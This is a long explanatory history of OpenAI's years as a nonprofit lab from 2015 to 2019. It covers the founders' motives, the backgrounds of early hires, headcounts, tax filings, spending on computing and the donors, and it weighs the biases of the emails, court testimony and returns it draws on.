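# OpenAI's early years as a small research lab, 2015 to 2019: staff, culture and funding

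## What OpenAI was between 2015 and 2019, and what records remain

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations, and kept that form until March 2019, when the nonprofit created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise investment. In these early years, counted here from the founding talks in summer 2015, it had no commercial product. Its staff published papers, released free software, and trained programs to play video games and control a robot hand.

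In *Introducing OpenAI*, published on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", and the lab would share any patents with the world. The post named nine staff. Ilya Sutskever, a researcher from Google, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The other seven were Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata. Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs. The funders had together "committed $1 billion", which was a pledge rather than money already received.

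### A machine-learning laboratory in 2015

Machine learning fits a computer program to examples of a task, so nobody has to write out the rules. Deep learning, the branch that mattered most in 2015, uses artificial neural networks, which are many layers of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network to label photographs, a computer runs a labelled photograph through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of labelled examples. The program acts and collects a reward, such as points in a game, and training makes the choices that led to the reward more likely.

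Work in a lab consisted largely of such experiments. A researcher thought of a new arrangement of layers or a new training rule, trained a network with it, and compared the score with the best published one. A better score could lead to a paper at one of the field's conferences, such as NIPS, which was under way the week OpenAI launched.

Neural networks were decades old, but only in the preceding few years had they begun to outperform other methods at recognising objects, translating text and transcribing speech. Google and Facebook could use all of these abilities immediately. Google had a research group called Google Brain, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London lab that was openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Facebook had opened its own lab, FAIR, in 2013. Universities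 could not match what these companies paid. In a February 2016 email in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman told Musk that Google was paying one researcher, Ian Goodfellow, $165,000 a year in cash and $600,000 in stock. Musk later testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a July 2017 email in which Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in deep learning, and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever was guessing how many GPUs rivals had, in an email that asked for more hardware, so only the rough size of the gap deserves much trust.

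That gap looked less serious in 2015 than it did two years later. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produce ideas, and that clusters "play a less important role". In June 2017 he explained that, until recently, a big cluster had let a company run many experiments at once but could not make one large experiment finish sooner, so an academic group could still compete. By July 2017 he wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible and expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year. A charity with a few dozen gifted people suited his 2016 view, but it was badly short of money for what he wanted in 2017.

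### Why the founders wanted a counterweight

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit structure under which the technology would belong to the world. Musk's account, which he gave in court in April 2026, starts with an argument in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. The two accounts are compatible, but Musk gave his from memory more than ten years later, while he was suing Altman.

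Brockman explained the reasoning in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a magazine's fact-checker. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent had objected to Musk that giving AI away does not make it safe and might make the world more dangerous. The sender's name is blacked out in the published email, but an exhibit at the 2026 trial identified him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Sutskever largely agreed with the objection. He reasoned that if AI improves very suddenly, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that publishes everything helps anyone unscrupulous who owns enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. Sharing was the right policy for now "for recruitment purposes", he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share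 the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

Within a month of the launch, the founders privately regarded open publication as temporary. They also said some of this in public. OpenAI told readers of a later version of its "About" page, saved by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to expect "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

### Researchers and engineers

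A lab hires researchers mainly to devise and test new methods, and usually expects them to have a PhD or published papers. It hires engineers mainly to build software or hardware, including the systems used to train models. Non-researchers are all staff who join without research training in machine learning, whether they work in engineering, communications, policy or operations.

In 2017, OpenAI was training a program to win a simpler, one-against-one version of Dota 2, a commercial video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. The research problem was how the program should learn. OpenAI used self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself. Its opponent is always about as good as it is, so it can win more only by finding new ways to play. Researchers decide what earns a reward, how large the network should be and which rule adjusts the weights.

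None of that works until engineers connect the program to the game, run many matches at once, send the results to the machines that adjust the weights, send the new weights back, and keep the system from crashing. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 processor cores, and that adding more improved the program's play.

The engineering also limits which ideas a researcher can try. Sutskever believed that breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because people cannot keep a longer experiment in their heads. If an idea needs a run of 100 weeks on one machine, nobody will wait two years for the result. If an engineer can split the run across 100 machines with little loss of efficiency, the result would take about a week.

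In practice, the line between research engineers and scientists was blurry. The launch post described the founding members as "world-class research engineers and scientists" but did not identify who held which role. The distinction still matters for who could join, since software companies had many strong engineers who had never studied machine learning.

### What a charity may do with money, pay and ownership

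In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Incorporation creates an organisation, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, separately decides whether to recognise it as a charity. Recognition frees the organisation from most income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

A US charity may keep a surplus, but it has no shareholders and may not pay the surplus to its founders, directors or staff as profit. Its assets must keep serving the charitable purpose even if it closes. Donors have no stake either. Fortune (2026), in a preview of Musk's lawsuit, explained that a donor who wants to overcome this limit must prove fraud, meaning that someone lied to him when he gave.

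A charity may pay whatever is reasonable for the work, and it may consider what companies pay for the same job, so it can legally pay a large salary to a researcher with rare skills. If it pays a senior insider too much, the recipient and any managers who knowingly approved the pay can owe penalty taxes.

A charity cannot offer its employees equity, which is much of the reason people in Silicon Valley join young companies. In June 2015 Altman proposed giving researchers a competitive salary plus equity in Y Combinator, whose value would not depend on what they built. Musk replied "Agree on all", but in November he complained that the arrangement "muddies the alignment of incentives" and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it. A charity may legally own all or part of a company, and the company may have outside investors. OpenAI later relied on this to create OpenAI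 LP, which it said would let it raise investment and attract employees with "startup-like equity", with a cap on everyone's returns.

### The main dates

- Around July 2015: Altman hosts a dinner in Menlo Park, California, about starting an AI lab. Brockman, Sutskever and Musk attend.
- 11 December 2015: the founders announce OpenAI.
- November 2016: the IRS recognises OpenAI as a tax-exempt charity.
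- 11 August 2017: OpenAI's program beats top professional players at one-against-one Dota 2.
- February 2018: Musk leaves.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, a short statement of principles that contains its definition of AGI.
- March 2019: the nonprofit creates OpenAI LP.

The approximate date of the dinner comes from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, a volunteer compilation. Its editors warn that well-documented events are more likely to be included, a bias that applies to everything known about the period.

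### The records and their biases

OpenAI's announcements are dated and name people, so they are the best starting point for who was there at the launch, but they are also advertising. Musk told Altman three days before the launch that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The draft they were exchanging warned candidates that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In the published version, the same sentence reads "the work is difficult" instead. The text may have changed again after publication. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the post the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. That copy reads that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's site today, the sentence ends "as possible", without "safely". Either OpenAI edited the page later or it sent out two versions.

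Tax returns are the hardest records to embellish. A US charity files a Form 990 each year, an officer signs it under penalty of perjury, and the public may read it. However, the staff figure includes everyone who drew a wage at any point in the calendar year, even interns and people who left in February, and excludes contractors. The form lists individual pay only for directors, officers, key employees and a handful of the best paid. Income excludes donated services, and most charities may remove donors' names from the public copy. Returns also tend to come out many months after the year they describe.

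The founders' emails show what they told one another before they knew how things would turn out, and include figures that nobody meant to publish. Some became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI posted others to rebut him, beginning that March with *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). Each side chose what helped it. For example, Musk's lawyers cited a September 2017 call to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. The fuller notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) show Musk asking how to turn the nonprofit into "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a company with shareholders. OpenAI's longer extracts also have cuts, and the company is not a neutral source, since it attributes Musk's conduct to "jealousy" on another page of its site.

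A second weakness of the emails, unrelated to the lawsuit, is that many are sales pitches. In one of his 2017 updates to Musk, then the lab's main donor, Sutskever promised to "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". Adversarial examples are inputs, such as pictures, altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, and researchers were still struggling with them years later. The released messages also come almost entirely from four or five people at the top, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary engineer's week.

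Testimony from the spring 2026 trial is the only recollection of these years given under oath and cross-examination. But the witnesses were describing events from eight to eleven years earlier, and a great deal of money was at stake. The verdict does not settle who was right, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026).

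First-person accounts are the only source for some things, such as how a programmer taught herself enough to be useful, but the people who write them are mostly those for whom it worked out. Applicants whom OpenAI turned down and staff who left unhappily after six months have less reason to write, and fewer readers if they do. Interviews with the founders have the same slant. Brockman was president of the company when he looked back on the early years in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which came out the day after OpenAI announced a new model.

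Reporters can check one person's account against another's, but only if people will talk, and those who do tend to be either authorised or aggrieved. Reporters also make mistakes when they work in haste. On launch day, Fortune (2015) wrote that technology giants had joined forces "to invest $1 billion" and later in the article called the sum "donated", when the funders had only promised it. Interviews pass on what the person interviewed wants known. In Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, Brockman named Xerox PARC, the Silicon Valley laboratory behind much of the modern personal computer, as an inspiration for OpenAI, and the article explained that nonprofit status would spare the lab short-term pressure from investors. The article records what a founder hoped for but doesn't show how the lab worked.

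Of the records that remain, the papers and code depend least on anyone's memory. They are dated and list their authors, and outsiders can run the code. But labs seldom publish failed projects, and author lists may omit the people who kept the machines running.

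## Published team lists: how many people worked there and what they had done before

OpenAI itself publicly introduced most of its early staff. The launch announcement named nine people, and over the next thirteen months the lab posted welcome notes on its website, with a sentence or two on each newcomer's last job, studies and achievements. Like the launch post, the notes were partly advertising (two include the line "we're still hiring"), but outsiders can easily check the names, employers and degrees in them.

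The surviving copies are undated, but other records supply most of the dates. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* (2016), a log of OpenAI pages shared on the forum Hacker News, lists team updates on 25 May and 16 August 2016. OpenAI's *Team++* is a little older, because it refers to the ICLR conference, held in Puerto Rico at the start of May, as still to come. The last update in the series, from January 2017, mentions work on Universe, which OpenAI had released in December as a platform for training programs on games and websites.

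### Whom the lab added in 2016

All four people who joined in the spring were machine-learning researchers. Ian Goodfellow had invented the generative adversarial network, a method behind much of that year's progress in generating images. Alec Radford had used it to build DCGAN, an unusually good image generator. Tim Salimans was an expert on the statistical side of the field. Yura Burda had finished a mathematics PhD at 24 and switched to machine learning eighteen months earlier.

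In May, Brockman welcomed eight more people in *Team update*. Only four of them had clearly done machine-learning research. Two of the four, Marcin Andrychowicz and Rafał Józefowicz, had succeeded in programming competitions before moving into deep learning, where Andrychowicz had spent a year and Józefowicz a year and a half. The other two, Prafulla Dhariwal and Paul Christiano, were still students. The remaining four were Kate Miltenberger, who came from an operations job; Ludwig Pettersson, formerly Stripe's creative director; Jonas Schneider, a recent graduate who had done much of the engineering on Gym, OpenAI's toolkit for testing reinforcement-learning programs; and Jie Tang, who had led the file-syncing team at Dropbox. Tang is a borderline case, since he had earlier worked in a robotics lab at Berkeley.

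Pieter Abbeel, the head of that lab, arrived next. OpenAI announced in *Welcome Pieter and Shivon* that he was taking leave from his professorship to work there full-time. The post also welcomed the investor Shivon Zilis, who became an adviser and so shouldn't be counted as staff.

The five people who joined in August had more varied backgrounds. Dario Amodei came from Google Brain. Scott Gray had written some of the fastest code available for running neural networks on GPUs, Filip Wolski came from high-frequency trading, Zain Shah had led deep-learning work at a startup, and Jack Clark was a journalist who had covered AI for Bloomberg. Popular Science's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Continues To Poach Talent* described the lab as "starting to diversify its staff". That seems right, since among the people OpenAI presented as permanent, four out of four had a clear record of machine-learning research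 in the spring, four out of eight in May, and one or two out of five in August.

Even some of the researchers were new to the field. The lab seems to have been willing to accept a mathematics PhD or a programming medal, plus about a year of good work in deep learning, in place of a long publication record. Wolski had won the two best-known international programming contests, and Jakub Pachocki, who joined a few months later, had won Google's contest.

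### The fifteen newcomers of January 2017

In OpenAI's *Team update* of January 2017, Tang, Clark and Brockman wrote that the team now had 45 people. They gave biographies of fifteen newcomers and named seven former interns who had become full-time staff. It is the best of the lists for learning what people had done before, because it has the most biographies and also gives the size of the whole team.

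This section groups the fifteen people by whether their last job before OpenAI was in research or engineering, counting the management of engineers as engineering. For anyone who came straight from a PhD, the PhD counts as the last job. The section also lists each person's degree, to show how much the degrees vary, and any machine-learning research in their biography. Machine-learning research here means devising or testing learning methods, at work or for a degree, and not just using them in a product.

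| Newcomer | Last job | Kind of job | Degree or study | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankur Handa | Research fellow, Imperial College London | Research | PhD, Imperial | Yes |
| Szymon Sidor | Reinforcement learning at Vicarious, an AI company | Research | Master's, MIT | Yes |
| Jakub Pachocki | Doctoral student, Carnegie Mellon | Research | PhD, Carnegie Mellon | No (doubtful) |
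| Yaroslav Bulatov | Engineer, Google Brain | Engineering | Not given | Yes |
| Aleks Kamko | Intern, Stripe | Engineering | Recent Berkeley graduate | Yes |
| Peter Welinder | Engineering lead, Dropbox | Engineering | Graduate work, Caltech | Yes (doubtful) |
| Bob McGrew | Head of engineering and product, Palantir | Engineering | PhD candidate, Stanford | No (doubtful) |
| Alex Ray | Engineer, Planet Labs (satellites) | Engineering | Textile engineering, North Carolina State | No |
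| Christopher Berner | Engineer, Facebook | Engineering | Not given | No |
| Erika Reinhardt | Director of product engineering, Planet Labs | Engineering | Mechanical engineering and computer science, MIT | No |
| Jeremy Schlatter | Engineer, Mailgun and Google | Engineering | Not given | No |
| Jonathan Gray | Engineer, Magic (text-message assistant) | Engineering | Electrical and computer engineering, Toronto | No |
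| Rachel Fong | Data engineer, Locu | Engineering | Computer science, MIT | No |
| Shariq Hashme | Startup founder; earlier at Gigster | Engineering | Computer science and electrical engineering, Maryland | No |
| Tom Brown | Co-founder and technical head, Grouper (social startup) | Engineering | Computational cognitive science, MIT | No |

By this rule, twelve of the fifteen had last worked in engineering. Nine of them (60% of the fifteen) had done no machine-learning research, and three (20%) had done some. Two others (13%) came from machine-learning research, and one (7%), Pachocki, came from research in another field.

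Three of the cases could be classified differently. McGrew had been a doctoral student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he studied multiagent systems, in which several decision-makers act at once. That is AI research but not obviously machine learning. He then spent a decade at Palantir, a data-analysis company that grew from 10 to 1,500 people while he was there, and OpenAI presumably hired him in 2016 for his management experience.

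Pachocki is harder to classify. His doctorate was on the theory of optimisation, and he had helped invent the fastest known algorithms for two mathematical problems. Training a neural network is an optimisation problem, so his field bordered on machine learning, and his biography reads like a researcher's. OpenAI gave his title as "Research Lead" on its tax return for 2018, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page of data from the charity's filings. With hindsight he belongs with the researchers, but nobody could have known that from the list.

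Welinder had done graduate work in computer vision, co-founded an AI startup, and then run Dropbox's machine-learning team with two others. Because his research was some years old, a stricter reader might count him as an engineering manager who knew the subject rather than a researcher. Bulatov's title was engineer, but he had designed the first system that beat humans at reading house numbers from street photographs, which many people would call research.

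However these cases are judged, more than half of the fifteen people had no machine-learning research. Under the rule, the figure is ten (67%). It falls to eight (53%) if McGrew's and Pachocki's work counts, and rises to eleven (73%) if neither their work nor Welinder's does. With so few people, reclassifying one changes the figure by almost seven percentage points. Short biographies also leave things out, so some of the "No" entries may be wrong.

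### Interns

The fifteen make the lab look more like an engineering company than it was, because most of the new researchers had first come as interns. All seven former interns on the January list appear in the notes from 2016, and six of them had already done machine-learning research. Peter Chen, Rocky Duan, Jonathan Ho and Rein Houthooft had worked on ways of teaching programs by reward or by imitation. Dhariwal had done research on speech and vision as an MIT undergraduate, and Christiano had won prizes for theoretical work that included online learning, the study of methods that update with each new piece of data. The seventh, Catherine Olsson, had done research in computational neuroscience and psychology. OpenAI credited her with software that let people use Gym from other programming languages.

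Including these seven, OpenAI hired 22 full-time staff, 11 of whom had done machine-learning research. Most of the engineers came directly from companies, and most of the researchers joined after a trial period.

The trial periods were fairly open-ended. In the spring OpenAI took seven people "for the summer", and expected some to keep collaborating after they went back to their universities. They ranged from undergraduates to Eric Price, a professor of theoretical computer science. In August OpenAI announced five more who would stay for "a more limited period of time". Dhariwal and Christiano bring the total to fourteen, though Brockman had welcomed them in May as ordinary team members, which suggests that the lab did not carefully distinguish temporary staff from ordinary members.

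Seven of the fourteen were full-time by January, a high rate, especially since several of the others were not looking for a job. Price already had a post, and Igor Mordatch was due to join the Carnegie Mellon faculty in September 2017. For a student with a paper or two, a few months at the lab was probably the most reliable way to get hired there, and it let OpenAI see how someone worked before making an offer.

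### Headcount

OpenAI's published lists name 47 people as staff by January 2017, including interns who had become employees. OpenAI put its total at 45, so at least two of the 47 had left or were no longer counted, and more than two if the 45 included anyone it had never announced.

The tax returns have higher numbers. Metz (2018) wrote that OpenAI employed 52 people in 2016, in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, a New York Times report based on the first full-year return. The return for 2018 had 113, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which republishes data from charity filings. Most of the gap arises because the form counts everyone employed during the year. The box on OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 is labelled "Total number of individuals employed in calendar year 2020".

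For 2016, the team lists and the tax return agree closely. The 47 plus the seven temporary people who did not become staff make 54 names, against 52 on the return. An exact match is not expected, because some of the January newcomers may have started after New Year and some visitors may never have been on the payroll. Civic Intelligence's copy of the same return shows only 16 people receiving more than $100,000 that year. Since the lab was recruiting from Google and Dropbox, many of the 52 had probably worked there for only part of the year.

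| Date or period | Staff | Source | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | 9 | OpenAI, launch post | Named founding staff |
| All of 2016 | 52 | Metz; Civic Intelligence | Everyone on the payroll at any time in the year |
| January 2017 | 45 | OpenAI, team update | The team at that date |
| July 2017 | 55 | OpenAI, Sutskever's email | Headcount at that date |
| All of 2017 | 99 (second-hand) | Figure attributed to the 2017 return | Everyone on the payroll at any time in the year |
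| All of 2018 | 113 | Civic Intelligence | Everyone on the payroll at any time in the year |
| March 2019 | About 100 | OpenAI, OpenAI LP post | Staff of the new company |
| All of 2020 | 11 | OpenAI, Form 990 | The nonprofit's own employees only |

The 2017 figure of 99 is less reliable than the figures for the years around it, because ProPublica's summary of that year's return has no staff count to confirm it. It is still plausible, since a lab that grew from 45 people to perhaps 70 over the year, took on summer interns and lost some staff could easily have paid 99 people. The figure fell to 11 in 2020 because most of the staff had by then moved to OpenAI LP, which does not file a charity's return, and not because of layoffs.

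The dated counts of 45, 55 and about 100 are the better guide to how big the lab felt from the inside. The whole-year figures, if read as snapshots, would suggest that the staff nearly doubled between 2016 and 2017, but the dated counts show it growing by ten in the first half of 2017. The increase may have been smaller still, as Sutskever did not specify whether his 55 included summer interns.

### The hiring plan of July 2017

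Sutskever gave the figure of 55 in an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, in which he also asked for 5,000 GPUs. He proposed having 80 people by January 2018, 120 by January 2019 and 200 by January 2020. He wrote that OpenAI had learned how to organise its existing team and was now "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas".

The lab had added a net ten people in the previous six months. The plan called for 25 more in the next six, then 40 in 2018 and 80 in 2019.

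OpenAI missed Sutskever's target of 120 people by January 2019, and had around 100 that March. According to its 2018 tax return, only 113 people were on the payroll at any time that year, so there cannot have been 120 at the end of December. The 113 include interns and people who left during the year, so the year-end number was probably about 100.

No count survives for January 2018. Steady growth from 55 to 100 over those twenty months would put the staff at just under 70 then, not 80. If OpenAI did reach 80 on time, it added only about 20 people in the next fourteen months. The nonprofit's returns cannot show whether it reached 200 by January 2020, for the same reason that the 2020 figure is so small.

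The lab missed an ambitious target, but its staff still nearly doubled in under two years. The shortfall may have been due to a lack of money or to selective hiring, and the headcounts fit either explanation. Sutskever listed new staff among the things that would "ultimately require large amounts of capital", and Musk, the main donor, left in February 2018. In February 2016 Musk had urged the founders to do whatever it took to bring in the best people, but he agreed with them that there was no point in rushing to hire weak ones.

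### Who is missing from the lists

OpenAI's notes covered arrivals but not departures. Metz named several people who left in 2017. Goodfellow went back to Google after eleven months, Karpathy became head of AI at Tesla, and Abbeel and two other researchers started Embodied Intelligence, a robotics company. Abbeel later returned as a part-time adviser. The lab therefore hired more people that year than its net growth shows, and it was replacing some of its best-known researchers while trying to expand.

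The lists include almost no support staff. Miltenberger is the only person on any of them whom OpenAI introduced as an operations or office worker. Chris Clark, who signed the 2018 tax return as chief operating officer, is on none of them. According to OpenAI's 2016 return, in Civic Intelligence's data, he worked twenty hours a week for the lab and twenty for a related organisation.

Contractors are missing from the headcounts too. In 2018 OpenAI paid an outside firm, Orion Security, for security services, so any guards the firm supplied would not be among the 113 employees. OpenAI also reported 20 volunteers that year. It started two training programmes in 2018, Fellows and Scholars, and it isn't clear whether their participants were counted as employees, as volunteers or not at all.

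It is hardest to establish who did what, because most of the notes cover only the newcomer's past and job titles are little help. On its tax returns, OpenAI used "Technical Staff" for both Abbeel, a professor, and Sidor, whose earlier jobs ranged from reinforcement learning to file-processing systems at Dropbox. Only a few entries mention the person's work at OpenAI. McGrew "focuses on robotics", Reinhardt was to manage the team as engineering director, and Schlatter had already written part of the software that lets Universe's programs see and control a remote computer screen.

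## Tax filings: how much money came in and where it went

The best evidence of what OpenAI's new staff earned and who paid them is in the documents the lab had to file with the government. These are an application for tax exemption, a registration in California, and the annual returns (Forms 990) for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Over those three years OpenAI reported $96.9 million in gifts, compared with the $1 billion its founders had announced. Most of its spending went to people at first, but by the end of the period most went to computing.

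### The application for tax exemption

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, gives 7 January 2016 as the date the lab first received money, four weeks after its launch. OpenAI applied for federal tax exemption on 1 September 2016, and the IRS approved it on 3 November, backdated to the day of incorporation. California requires charities to register within thirty days of receiving money, and OpenAI registered more than eighteen months late.

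In its application to the IRS, OpenAI said it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and no role in "developing commercial products or equipment", according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It would own its inventions and give away its results and software. It wanted to build a program that could solve many different games, a robot that could do housework, and software that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. Andrew Steinberg, a charity lawyer whom AP consulted, found the application typical. He saw nothing wrong with a later change of plan as long as OpenAI reported it on its annual returns, which it did.

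OpenAI made no grants in any of the three years and spent everything on its own lab, although its certificate of incorporation and bylaws would suit a foundation that pays other people to do research. The certificate gave the charity's specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology, and the bylaws have an article on making grants.

### Three years of income and spending

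The figures below are in millions of dollars, rounded, so the columns may not add up exactly. They come from ProPublica's summaries and Civic Intelligence's copies of the returns.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 13.8 | 33.2 | 50.0 |
| Total spending | 11.2 | 28.7 | 51.5 |
| Salaries and benefits | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| Cloud computing | 2.3 | 7.9 (second-hand) | 30.6 |
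| All other spending | 1.9 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Net assets at year end | 2.6 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

The computing figure is what people usually quote from OpenAI's 2017 tax return. It is at least possible, because OpenAI spent $12.9 million that year on everything other than staff.

Staff fell from 63% of the budget in 2016 to 30% in 2018, while cloud computing rose from 21% to 59%. The computing bill grew thirteenfold in those two years, and if the 2017 figure is right, that growth accounts for almost the whole rise in spending between 2017 and 2018. OpenAI rented nearly all of this capacity, and the equipment it owned at the end of 2018 had cost only $1.9 million. Sutskever had told Musk in February 2016 that clusters mattered less than people, but by July 2017 he was asking for thousands of GPUs, and the budget shifted toward computing some months later.

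Staff costs fell slightly in 2018 even though more people worked there. Legal fees rose from $162,000 in 2016 to $725,000 in 2018. The largest legal bills came from Goodwin Procter ($368,000) and from Adler & Colvin ($180,000), the charity specialists who had handled the exemption application. Some of this money probably paid for designing OpenAI LP, which OpenAI created only months later.

At the end of 2018 OpenAI had $19.2 million in the bank, but Civic Intelligence's copy of the return also lists $23.8 million in liabilities. Of that, $15.3 million was deferred revenue, money OpenAI had received but could not yet count as income. The charity's total assets exceeded its liabilities by $2.2 million, equal to about fifteen days of spending at that year's rate.

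### The $1 billion and what arrived

Contributions from 2016 to 2019 totaled $130.5 million, about 13% of the $1 billion in the launch announcement. This slightly overstates the early lab's funding because it includes all $33.6 million from 2019, although OpenAI LP took over most of the work that March.

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, according to emails quoted by Fortune (2024). He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment, a figure that was not a total of existing promises, and offered to cover whatever the others did not give. By the end of 2018 the lab had received almost exactly $100 million.

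The announcement didn't say when the money would be paid, and it said OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. A low total by 2019 therefore doesn't prove that any particular funder broke a promise. Musk's offer to make up the difference is harder to excuse, and OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him on it at the 2026 trial.

### A $20 million promise that changed the trend

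OpenAI's income rose by 50% in 2018 according to its tax return, but its audited accounts show only $30.0 million for that year. The entire difference between the two 2018 totals is a single $20 million gift. According to OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, a donor promised the money in 2017 and paid it in 2018. Accounting rules treat an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it, so the audited accounts count the gift in 2017, while the tax return counts it in 2018, when the money arrived.

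Assuming the tax returns and audited accounts differed in no other way, audited income was about $53.2 million in 2017 and fell by 44% in 2018. The 2018 deficit was $1.6 million on the tax return and $21.6 million in the audited accounts. The tax return is the better guide to whether OpenAI could pay its bills, but the income on it could rise in a year when donors' enthusiasm fell, or the reverse.

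Under the same rule, the auditors would have counted the $1 billion as income at the start if it had been an unconditional promise, and treated later payments as instalments. Instead they counted the other $30 million that OpenAI received in 2018 as new income. This suggests that, in accounting terms, the launch commitment was closer to a statement of intent.

### Donors with names attached

The public copies of the returns show "RESTRICTED" in place of the donors' names. Court testimony, other charities' records and one donor's own website still make it possible to trace how much four of the donors gave.

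| Donor | Amount | Period | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | About $38 million, including rent | From December 2015 | Testimony, 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million promised | 2017 to 2019 | Its grant page |
| YC Org | $16.0 million | 2017 | Cause IQ |
| Sam Altman | $3.8 million | 2016 | OpenAI's return |

Together they come to about $88 million, which leaves at least $43 million of the $130.5 million without a known donor. The launch announcement also named Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services and Infosys among the funders, and presumably some of the remaining money came from them.

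**Altman's loan.** The exemption application listed a $10 million loan from Altman, but the 2016 return shows that he lent $3.75 million for operations, under a written agreement that the board had approved. OpenAI recorded $34,637 of interest on the loan, then reported a gift of $3,784,637. That is exactly the loan plus the interest, so Altman evidently forgave the debt. OpenAI probably never drew the other $6.25 million, since it owed less than $100,000 at the end of the year. At the end of 2017 it again owed money to an insider, $3.0 million, but that debt was gone a year later.

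**The other $10 million of 2016.** Excluding Altman's gift, contributions in 2016 were exactly $10,000,000. Another calculation in the return gives a clue to their source. The IRS had classed OpenAI as a public charity, a status meant for organisations with broad support, rather than a private foundation, which usually has a few rich donors and stricter rules. To show how broad its support is, a charity counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of the total, a limit of $275,694 for OpenAI that year. Gifts from other public charities count in full.

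OpenAI excluded $3,508,943 as excess, which is exactly Altman's gift minus the $275,694 cap, and excluded none of the other $10 million. Either at least 37 donors each gave no more than the cap, or, far more likely, the money came from other public charities. Gifts directly from Musk or from a private foundation would have been subject to the cap, but gifts from a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity through which a wealthy person gives, would not. This inference assumes the form was filled in correctly, and a new charity had little reason to take care over a test it did not yet have to pass.

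YC Org, the charity that was the legal entity behind Y Combinator's research arm, gave OpenAI $16,028,500 for general support in 2017, according to Cause IQ, a database of charities' returns. That was almost half of the contributions OpenAI received that year. Cause IQ also lists Altman as YC Org's chief executive and Chris Clark as its president and treasurer. Both sat on OpenAI's board.

Some of YC Org's money may have come from Musk. According to one account of his testimony, he gave $5 million every quarter. Four such gifts in 2016 would have totaled $20 million, twice what OpenAI received that year from everyone except Altman. The testimony and the tax returns can both be right if Musk gave part of that money to YC Org, which passed it on to OpenAI in 2017. In that case, the table counts some dollars twice, and more than $43 million has no known donor.

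In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director joined OpenAI's board. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), published by Open Philanthropy, states that the grant was not an investment and brought no equity. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, also lists the grant. If the first $10 million arrived in 2017, YC Org and Open Philanthropy together supplied 78% of that year's gifts. The unexplained $20 million promise equals the two remaining instalments, but Open Philanthropy had planned to pay those a year apart, so the match may be a coincidence.

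### Musk's $38 million and OpenAI's "less than $45 million"

Musk's account of his own gifts has changed. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million (Fortune, 2023). Under oath in April 2026 he was questioned about a figure of $38 million. Ruwitch (2026), covering the trial for NPR, wrote that Musk still put his contributions above $100 million if "other intangibles" such as his reputation were included. He also claimed credit for naming the lab and for connections that helped it find talent and computing power. These contributions may have been valuable, but they would not appear on a tax return.

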